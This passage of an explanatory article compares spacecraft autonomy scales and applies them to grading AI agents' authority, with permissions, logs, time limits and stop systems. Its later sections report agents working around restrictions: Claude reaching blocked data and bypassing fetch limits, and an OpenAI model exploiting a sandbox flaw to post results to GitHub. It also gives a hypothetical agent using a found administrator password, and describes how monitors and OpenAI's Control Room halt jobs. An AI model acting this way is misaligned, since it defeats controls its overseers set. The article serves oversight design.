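| 9 | Works out new tasks after foreseen changes, for example when a partner satellite fails |
| 10 | Does the same after changes that nobody foresaw, and adapts the mission's objectives |

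The Air Force goals corresponded to about Level 5. The durations were separate from the levels, as in ECSS. Marshall considered whether operators had to repair faults, but not whether they had to approve the spacecraft's plans.

The upper levels include abilities that ECSS doesn't grade. A Level 8 spacecraft would have to keep operating despite a design error like the one that interrupted Remote Agent's test on Deep Space 1. ECSS could still grade Remote Agent E4, because its scale doesn't cover how well functions cope with their own defects.

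The JPL scale's weakness is that it combines normal operations and fault handling in one sequence of levels. A satellite that writes its own command sequences but waits for operators after a fault has the main ability of Level 6 but lacks that of Level 5. Since the levels are cumulative, it can't be rated above Level 4. ISO's routine levels have a similar problem with data storage.

#### The 2025 proposals

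In *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels*, Baker and Phillips (2025) reviewed scales from many fields, including the four European execution levels, and proposed their own six-level scale. They modelled it on the scales for cars and aircraft so that lawmakers and the public would find it familiar. The US Air Force Research Laboratory sponsored the work.

| Level | What the spacecraft does | What the ground does |
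|---|---|---|
| 0 | Enters safe mode when something goes wrong | Analyses everything and determines all actions |
| 1 | Reports its own view of its situation | Checks the reports and commands the spacecraft |
| 2 | Predicts risks and devises responses | Starts any response |
| 3 | Responds to faults and risks, and proposes mission plans | Approves the mission plans |
| 4 | Makes and carries out mission plans | Monitors them on a regular schedule |
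| 5 | Also sets the parameters of its own mission | Checks occasionally |

At Level 3, unlike Level 4, a satellite needs approval from the ground before it acts. A satellite at either level could work out that radar is the best choice for a cloudy volcano, but a Level 3 satellite would miss the image if it passed the volcano while out of contact. An E3 satellite with a simple cloud rule would get the image, because the ground approved the response when it wrote the rule. A spacecraft with more capable software can therefore achieve less if it has narrower permission to act.

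Level 5 goes beyond E4. ECSS has no level for a spacecraft that sets its own goals, although ERGO, the European robot software, could add a goal when it detected an interesting rock.

A second paper, *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Baker and Phillips, 2025), added a matching scale for the ground. The ECSS levels don't distinguish a staffed control centre from one that runs itself. The automated network that sent EO-1 to photograph floods would therefore not count towards an ECSS level, but it would rank high on a scale for the ground.

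Baker and Phillips also apply the same six levels to a group of satellites as a whole. An earlier scale for drones put single aircraft on its lower levels and groups on its upper ones, which implied that every member of a group must already be highly autonomous. Baker and Phillips rejected this arrangement because a simple satellite can still be useful in a group.

### The volcano picture on each scale

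The scales can be compared by what determines a machine's level.

| Scale | Who decides | Who approves | Who takes over after a failure | Conditions | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECSS execution levels | Yes | No | No | No | Set separately |
| Sheridan and Verplank | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | Yes, by function | Yes | No | No | No |
| SAE International | Yes, except for the destination | No | Yes | Yes | No |
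| Train grades | In part | No | Yes | No | No |
| Marshall | Yes | No | Yes | In part | Set separately |
| Baker and Phillips | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Suppose four versions of the volcano satellite, one at each execution level, try to take the picture. After a serious fault, each enters safe mode by itself and waits for operators, as at F1. None of the other scales comes with a conversion to ECSS, so these matches are inferences from the definitions.

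| Scale | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 1 | 1 | 1 or 7 | 7 |
| SAE International | 0 | 0 | No single match | 4, in part |
| Marshall | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Baker and Phillips | 0 | 0 | Between 0 and 3 | 4, in part |

No other scale in the table separates E1 from E2, because the two levels differ in when people decide, and the other scales mostly record who decides. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, a person who hands over a finished plan has done the whole job, whether the computer carries it out now or next week. The timing matters less for undersea and road vehicles, since someone is usually in contact with them. For a spacecraft, it determines whether the mission can continue between ground station passes.

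Live control and stored plans both correspond to SAE Level 0. An operator who flies the satellite live is like a remote driver, and SAE doesn't count remote driving as automation. A stored plan is like ordinary cruise control, which SAE puts at Level 0 because it holds a set speed without responding to outside events, such as the car in front slowing down. A satellite can follow a stored plan for weeks because its path is so predictable, while a car that didn't respond to its surroundings would crash within minutes.

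The E1 and E2 satellites have a safe mode, which belongs to Level 3 on Marshall's scale, but it doesn't raise their level because they lack the event-driven operations of Level 2. The E4 satellite stays at Level 4 because it waits for operators after a fault. If it could recover from foreseen faults, it would move to Level 6 without any change to its planner.

Where E3 falls on other scales depends on whether the person who wrote a rule or the software that applies it makes the decision. This question is as old as the ten levels. In the late 1970s, a student in Sheridan's laboratory at MIT was building a robot arm that could take a nut off a bolt by turning it and pulling. If the force rose above a limit, the nut was still on, and the arm turned it again. The operator had written every step, which suggests level 1, but the arm decided when to stop, which suggests level 7. E3 is also hard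 to place on Baker and Phillips's scale. Below Level 3, the spacecraft has almost no authority to act, and from Level 3 it acts on plans that it devised itself. A spacecraft following the cloud rule fits neither description, because it acts on a plan that somebody else devised.

The E4 satellite matches Baker and Phillips's Level 4 for planning but falls below that level for fault management, because it can only respond to a fault by entering safe mode.

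#### Why E3 has no single SAE equivalent

A single cloud rule probably belongs at SAE Level 0. It acts only briefly, like automatic emergency braking, which SAE doesn't count as driving automation because it doesn't do any of the driving for a sustained period.

A satellite that runs much of its work through rules and procedures is harder to place. Imagine three such satellites with identical software.

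- Operators watch the first one throughout each imaging session and correct it when necessary. This resembles Level 2.
- The second works unsupervised, but after a fault an operator has to take over within minutes. This resembles Level 3.
- The third works out of contact and puts itself into safe mode after a fault. This resembles Level 4.

All three are at E3. ECSS's rules on safe mode and response times would normally rule out a satellite that needs help within minutes, but the definition of E3 doesn't. SAE's levels depend on who supervises and who takes over, and E3 specifies neither.

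At E4, the satellite's planner chooses which target to photograph, which is closer to choosing a destination than to driving. SAE leaves the choice of destination to people at every level, including Level 5. Level 4 can describe how the satellite carries out its plan and protects itself, but no SAE level covers the choice of target that makes it E4.

### The case against levels

In a 2012 report on autonomy, the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop using autonomy levels altogether. The board argued that levels draw attention to the machine and away from how people and machines work together. It also argued that they give the impression that a vehicle has one fixed level and that the levels form a single scale of increasing difficulty. The board proposed replacing them with a framework that sets out which decisions people make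 and which computers make, how this division changes between phases of a mission, and what trade-offs each choice creates elsewhere in the system.

Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, defended levels of automation in 2018. She argued that designers still have to decide how much of each function to automate, and that this decision strongly affects whether people understand what is going on and can step in. Designers and researchers can use a scale to describe the options without having to give a whole machine one number or keep that number fixed.

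The objection to rating autonomy with a single number applies only partly to the ECSS scales. In 2013 Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues pointed out that "autonomy" mixes at least two things, a machine's ability to look after itself and its freedom from outside control. ECSS mostly separates them, using execution levels to describe who directs the spacecraft, and storage, durations and fault management to describe how well it can manage alone. A weather satellite can therefore be rated E2 for execution and still survive alone for a month.

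But the execution scale still gives one number to many functions. EO-1 planned its own images while people planned its orbit changes, and ERGO can change level during the day. SAE grades each feature while it is in use, which would suit both cases. The need for this may grow if designers spread autonomy through the spacecraft, because a single level would then reveal little about any one part. *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (Baker, Wojcik and Phillips, 2025) argues for putting decision-making software around every control loop, from the whole vehicle down to components, instead of relying on a single master brain.

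The steps between levels can also be arbitrary. Baker and Phillips regard autonomy as a continuous range, and the scales they reviewed had anything from four levels to eleven. They found that the diagram for one eleven-level scale, from the US standards institute NIST, separated only five levels. The same objection applies to ECSS, as the control procedure with a short search showed, but a contract can avoid the problem by listing the functions it requires.

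Another complaint is that people read a higher number as progress. ECSS never recommends a higher level, but it doesn't warn against that reading as clearly as SAE does. The farm-imaging company did better with E2 and extra passes than with E3. A level also doesn't indicate how difficult the task is or how much to trust the software. Baker and Phillips note that none of the scales they reviewed explicitly includes the complexity of the system, its surroundings or its task. They point to separate nine-step scales by Hobbs and colleagues for the readiness of autonomous space systems and for trust in them.

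The objection about teamwork affects ECSS most. Some evidence suggests that levels predict how well people cope when automation fails. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments and found that more automation generally helped with routine work but left people worse at handling failures, especially once the automation chose actions instead of only supplying information. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning later looked for the same trade-off among professional operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator and didn't find it. The effect may therefore be weaker in skilled teams, and neither result comes from spacecraft control. If the trade-off does apply to spacecraft, the step to E4 deserves particular care because on-board software starts choosing actions at that level.

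The execution levels don't cover how many operators are on duty, what they know about the planner, or how long they need to understand a situation before they act. The standard's rules on telemetry and ground control don't make up for this, since SOHO's operators had telemetry and control but still switched off the wrong gyroscope.

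## Can the scale be used to grade the authority of AI agents?

The scale is only partly suitable for grading the authority of AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to pursue a task over many steps. Like a spacecraft, it may work for hours with nobody watching, so the people responsible for it must decide beforehand what it may do. The ECSS approach to records, durations and faults suits agents fairly well, but the execution levels suit them badly because they don't limit which commands the software may issue and would put nearly every agent at E4.

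### How people grade agents now

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role that the user plays.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Acts on command | Direct every action |
| L2 | Collaborator | Plans and works together with the user | Edit the agent's work or take over at any point |
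| L3 | Consultant | Leads, and asks the user for expertise and preferences | Answer the agent's questions |
| L4 | Approver | Works alone until it fails or reaches a risky step | Approve consequential actions, and set beforehand which ones need approval |
| L5 | Observer | Plans and does everything | Read activity logs and use an emergency off switch |

Companies can already use these levels in risk assessments. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents into risk tiers, adopts them and calls for stricter controls at the higher levels. It traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, SAE's levels for cars, and the "Levels of AGI" that Morris and colleagues proposed for general-purpose AI, but not to the ECSS levels.

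The level names can be as misleading as the numbers. The AI gives the advice at level 2 of the scale by Morris and colleagues, "AI as a consultant", whereas the human is the consultant at L3 of the scale by Feng and colleagues. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, covers both scales. It also repeats Feng and colleagues' distinction between autonomy, which is how far an agent acts without its user, and capability, which is how well it performs on tests, so a very capable agent that asks before every step has little autonomy.

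Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades agents on separate dimensions instead of giving them a single number. These dimensions include the complexity of the goals an agent can handle and its generality, which runs from specialists in one task to agents that can move between fields. Cihon and colleagues' *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes grading an agent from its orchestration code, the ordinary program that runs the model, without running the agent. This is close to the ECSS method of grading a spacecraft by the functions on board, and it avoids the cost and risk of a live test.

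Nobody seems to have applied the ECSS levels to AI agents, so the weekend example later in this section is new, and no developer has tried it.

### How much autonomy people give agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at how people used agents in late 2025 and early 2026. In interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds before the agent finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January. It rose smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests to Anthropic that the models could have handled more autonomy than users gave them.

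Users also changed how they supervised the agent as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving each action about 20% of the time, while people with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped checking every step and started watching for problems, and none of the five user roles describes this very well.

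Anthropic also had Claude score almost a million tool calls (single uses of a tool) by its customers' agents on a scale from 1 to 10. The table gives average scores for groups of similar actions.

| Activity | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Showing medical records to users who request them | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
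| Routine checks that a system is working | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Anthropic couldn't tell which of these actions were real and which were simulations. Still, the agents that handled chemicals mostly followed instructions but scored much higher for risk than the agents that checked systems by themselves. Similarly, a stored engine burn at E2 could do more damage to a satellite than an E4 planner that controlled only a camera.

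### A coding agent alone for a weekend

Suppose an online shop wants to move its software to a new database library. A developer starts an agent at 18:00 on Friday and comes back at 09:00 on Monday, 63 hours later. The agent works on a copy of the shop's code and makes a tool call every 20 seconds on average. (The figures are invented.)

#### Execution

What the developer leaves behind on Friday determines the execution level.

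| Level | What the developer leaves | What happens over the weekend |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Nothing, because the agent needs live instructions | Nothing |
| E2 | A list of commands with start times | The computer runs the list, whether or not each command works |
| E3 | Rules, such as "if a file fails its tests, restore the old version and go on to the next file" | The computer updates every file that the rules can handle |
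| E4 | A goal, which is that every test passes with the new library | The agent picks the files, the changes and the order, and tries something else when a test fails |

Almost all AI agents left to work alone would get the same grade on the execution scale, E4. Ordinary scripts can do the work at E2 and E3, and people use an agent because they want E4. The scale is useful for spacecraft partly because so few of them reach that level.

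One agent at E4 might choose only the order in which it updates the files, while another might redesign the whole database. The one-line ECSS entry for E4 doesn't distinguish between them. It also doesn't specify whether the agent needs approval for its plan, so an E4 agent could be at either the approver level (L4) or the observer level (L5).

#### Records

At D1, the agent would record important events, such as failed tests, errors and changes of plan. At D2, it would record everything, including each command and its full output.

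Memory is a constraint on a spacecraft but hardly matters for this agent. It makes 11,340 tool calls in 63 hours, and at 8 kilobytes per call the full record takes up about 91 megabytes. Reading the record is much harder, because at 30 seconds per call the developer would need more than 94 hours, longer than the agent worked.

The company therefore needs D2 for investigating problems and a short D1 list that somebody will read. It should also keep both where the agent can't edit them, because a coding agent's tools can change files, including logs.

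#### Faults

The 2008 fault levels raise a problem that spacecraft designers rarely face. Suppose the test database crashes at 03:00 on Saturday. At F1, the agent saves its work, reports the fault and waits until 09:00 on Monday, which wastes 54 hours. At F2, which is clearly better here, it restarts the database and carries on.

Now suppose the database is working but rejects the agent's password because it has expired. The agent searches the shop's files, finds an administrator's password and logs in with that. Under the wording of F2, this is a successful recovery because the agent has restored a working configuration and resumed its output, even though the shop's owner would probably consider the login unauthorized.

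A command on a spacecraft usually fails because something has broken. An agent's command may also fail because somebody decided that the agent shouldn't run it, and F2 doesn't distinguish between these cases. The company could grade the agent F2 for crashed programs and full disks, and F1 for cases where it is denied access.

It is still worth grading a safe stop separately from a return to work. Feng and colleagues list what happens after somebody uses the off switch as one of the open questions for L5. The ECSS rules on safe mode answer that question for spacecraft.

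Stopping is easy for an agent that works on a copy. If the agent were instead halfway through restructuring the shop's live customer records, an immediate stop could leave the shop unable to take orders, so the company would have to specify a safe state, such as the last complete backup, and a way to reach it that doesn't depend on the agent.

Anthropic already uses a response that resembles F1. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a program that sorts actions into types) that checks for models aggressively probing or trying to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly getting internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task without automatically resuming it, and alerts a person.

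#### Time alone and response time

None of the agent scales described above specifies how long an agent may work alone, so an L5 agent could do so for ten minutes or a month. The ECSS mission constants would fill this gap, but one of them would have to change from a minimum to a maximum.

NOM_OPS_PER is the minimum time a spacecraft must be able to work alone. A spacecraft that needs to manage 30 days is better if it can manage 40. For the coding agent, the company wants a maximum, after which the agent must stop until somebody has looked at its work. If the developer checks at 10:00 on Saturday and Sunday, the longest gap between checks is 24 hours, so a sensible limit is 24 hours, which stops the agent if the developer misses a check.

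The human response time can keep its ECSS meaning. If the company's on-call engineer needs up to two hours to answer an alert, the agent must never depend on a faster answer.

Questions also use up this time. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it stopped most often to offer the user a choice of approaches. If the weekend agent stops for a question at 19:00 on Friday and nobody is on call, it loses the 15 hours until the first check. The developer could tell it to set such questions aside and continue with other files.

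#### The complete grade

| Item | Setting for the weekend |
|---|---|
| Execution | E4, for the copy of the code |
| Records | D2, plus a short list of events for each check |
| Faults | F2 for crashed programs and full disks, otherwise F1 |
| Longest time alone | 24 hours |
| Human response time | 2 hours |
| Editing files and running tests | On |
| Internet access | Off |
| Starting other agents | Off |
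| Changing the live shop | Off |

The last four rows follow the ECSS rule that the ground can switch each autonomous function on or off. They aren't part of any level. If the company turned on "Changing the live shop", the agent could delete every customer's account, and its grade would still be E4, D2 and F2 for the listed faults.

The ECSS rule on commands is a poor model for an agent's permissions. It lets on-board procedures issue any command the ground can send, so applying it to the weekend agent would give the agent all of the developer's own permissions.

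### Does a disabled function stay disabled?

The four switches are useful only if turning a function off prevents the software from doing what that function did. The ECSS rule that a disabled function stays disabled assumes that the rest of the software won't look for another way to do the same thing.

That assumption is much weaker for agents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four types of unintended action by Claude. Two involved working around a restriction. Claude reached data that was behind an access token (a kind of digital key) or a fee, and it used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching pages. It also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website.

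In both workarounds, Claude got the blocked result another way and left the restriction in place, so an engineer who tested only whether the setting had changed would find nothing wrong. Neither is quite a case of an agent turning a disabled function back on, because the tokens and fees protected other people's data and the fetching tool was limited but not off.

A case from OpenAI comes closer. The company told a model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the instructions for NanoGPT, the coding project it was working on, said to submit them through GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the project's instructions. Its sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, was supposed to block outside access, but after about an hour the model found a vulnerability and submitted the results. People had disabled a function, and the model in effect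 re-enabled it.

The controls that limit an agent's authority are sometimes faulty from the start. When Anthropic checked recent internal evaluations, it found that staff had set up some sandboxes wrongly and that models had used the gaps. It found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling to reach systems it wasn't supposed to.

It isn't known how common the workarounds are. In *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, Rijo (2026) points out that the October report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, but its review hadn't finished. The cases show that a project can't assume the ECSS rule will hold, but they aren't enough to estimate how often it would fail.

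Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools worked reliably. For the weekend agent, "Internet access: off" should similarly mean that the computer has no connection, not just that the agent has no browser, because an agent that can write and run programs may be able to reach a website without one.

### How quickly can people stop an agent?

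In November 2026, OpenAI described a central system for stopping the models in its research. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives a limit of 35 seconds between a decision to intervene and the end of the model's output. The ECSS response times are in hours, but this doesn't show that an agent is easier to control than a spacecraft, because they measure the time that a design must allow people to react. OpenAI's limit applies only after a person or program has decided to intervene.

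凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps:

1. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model at work.
2. If it finds a serious problem, it sends the job's identifier to Control Room.
3. The next time the job requests output from its model, the system checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If it doesn't, the system refuses the request.

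The 35-second delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of earlier permission checks, which can be slightly out of date. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

For a distant spacecraft, the shortest action that operators could interrupt depended on the signal delay and on how long they took to decide. The 35 seconds take the place of the signal delay. The decision still has to be made, and over a weekend that usually takes the longest. Suppose the company has a similar system, and its agent starts doing something harmful at 02:00 on Sunday.

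| Who or what decides | Time before the decision | Tool calls before the stop |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, at the 10:00 check | 8 hours | About 1,440 |
| The on-call engineer, after an alert | 2 hours | About 360 |
| An automatic monitor | 1 minute | About 5 |
| A classifier that checks each call first | None | 0 |

A company that wrote "35 seconds" in the row for human response time would be wrong by a factor of about 200. Automatic monitors can remove most of the delay, but only for problems they recognise. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes one such monitor. OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection, and the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Internet access is fairly easy to detect, unlike a subtle error in the shop's payment code.

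Stopping the model's output may not stop everything the model has started, either. If the weekend agent has launched a program that deletes old files, that program can keep running without the model, so the stop needs to cover such programs too.

Control Room also shows where an agent and a spacecraft should behave differently. If it fails or somebody tampers with it, the system refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until it is working again. A spacecraft that loses contact has to keep working, because it could lose its power supply if it stopped controlling its pointing. A paused research job loses time, and most office agents are more like the research job than the spacecraft.

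The 35-second limit applies to OpenAI's research jobs, and a company using an agent may not have the same protection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, treats research, internal use and public release as separate stages with different safeguards.

### Levels or permissions?

The main alternative to grading an agent's autonomy is to grade its permissions. The company would list what the agent may do freely, what it may do only with approval, and what it may never do.

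This has a large advantage over any execution level. If the agent can't reach the live shop, it can't delete the customers' accounts, no matter how it makes decisions or how badly it misunderstands the task. The company can also test the restriction by trying the forbidden action. EO-1 worked this way, since its planner controlled almost everything except the burns that changed its orbit.

The list of dangerous actions might be short. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls it studied were irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of all the calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic couldn't see every safeguard its customers used, but restricting permissions is clearly a familiar practice.

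Permission lists work less well when nobody is there to approve requests. If 0.8% of the weekend agent's calls were irreversible and each needed approval, there would be about 91 requests. If the agent waited two hours for each and did no other work in the meantime, the waiting would take 182 hours, but the weekend lasts only 63. The company would have to forbid those actions, approve them in batches or pay somebody to be available throughout the weekend. Unlike a permission list, a grade that includes a human response time shows this problem before the weekend starts.

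Approval can also become a formality. Feng and colleagues ask how designers can prevent "meaningless approvals" at L4. The growing use of automatic approval among experienced Claude Code users suggests that many people stop wanting to check every step.

A more basic difficulty, according to OpenAI, is that controls that block or approve single actions were designed for assistants that take a few steps at a time, and they may miss a problem that develops over hours or days. In the GitHub case, the model spent an hour looking for a way out. Many of the steps in such a search could look like ordinary debugging when reviewed one by one. A permission list doesn't restrict how long a model keeps trying, but a limit on how long it can work unsupervised does. A check every 30 minutes would have given a person a chance to notice the search before it succeeded, although the person could still have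 missed it.

Permissions should still come first, because a 24-hour limit can't prevent an action that takes one second, and even a complete record of a deleted database doesn't restore it. Once the company has removed the actions it can't accept, the parts of the ECSS template on time, records and faults cover much of what the permission list leaves out. The execution level adds the least, since the weekend agent's settings would be almost as informative without "E4", as long as they still described the task.

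The company would also need to record which model the settings were for. A spacecraft's rules and procedures stay the same until somebody changes them. But if the shop's developer switches the agent to a newer model, the agent can become much better at getting around the settings in the table, even if none of them change. In OpenAI's account, earlier models faced the same conflict between instructions but failed to find a vulnerability and gave up on the submission.
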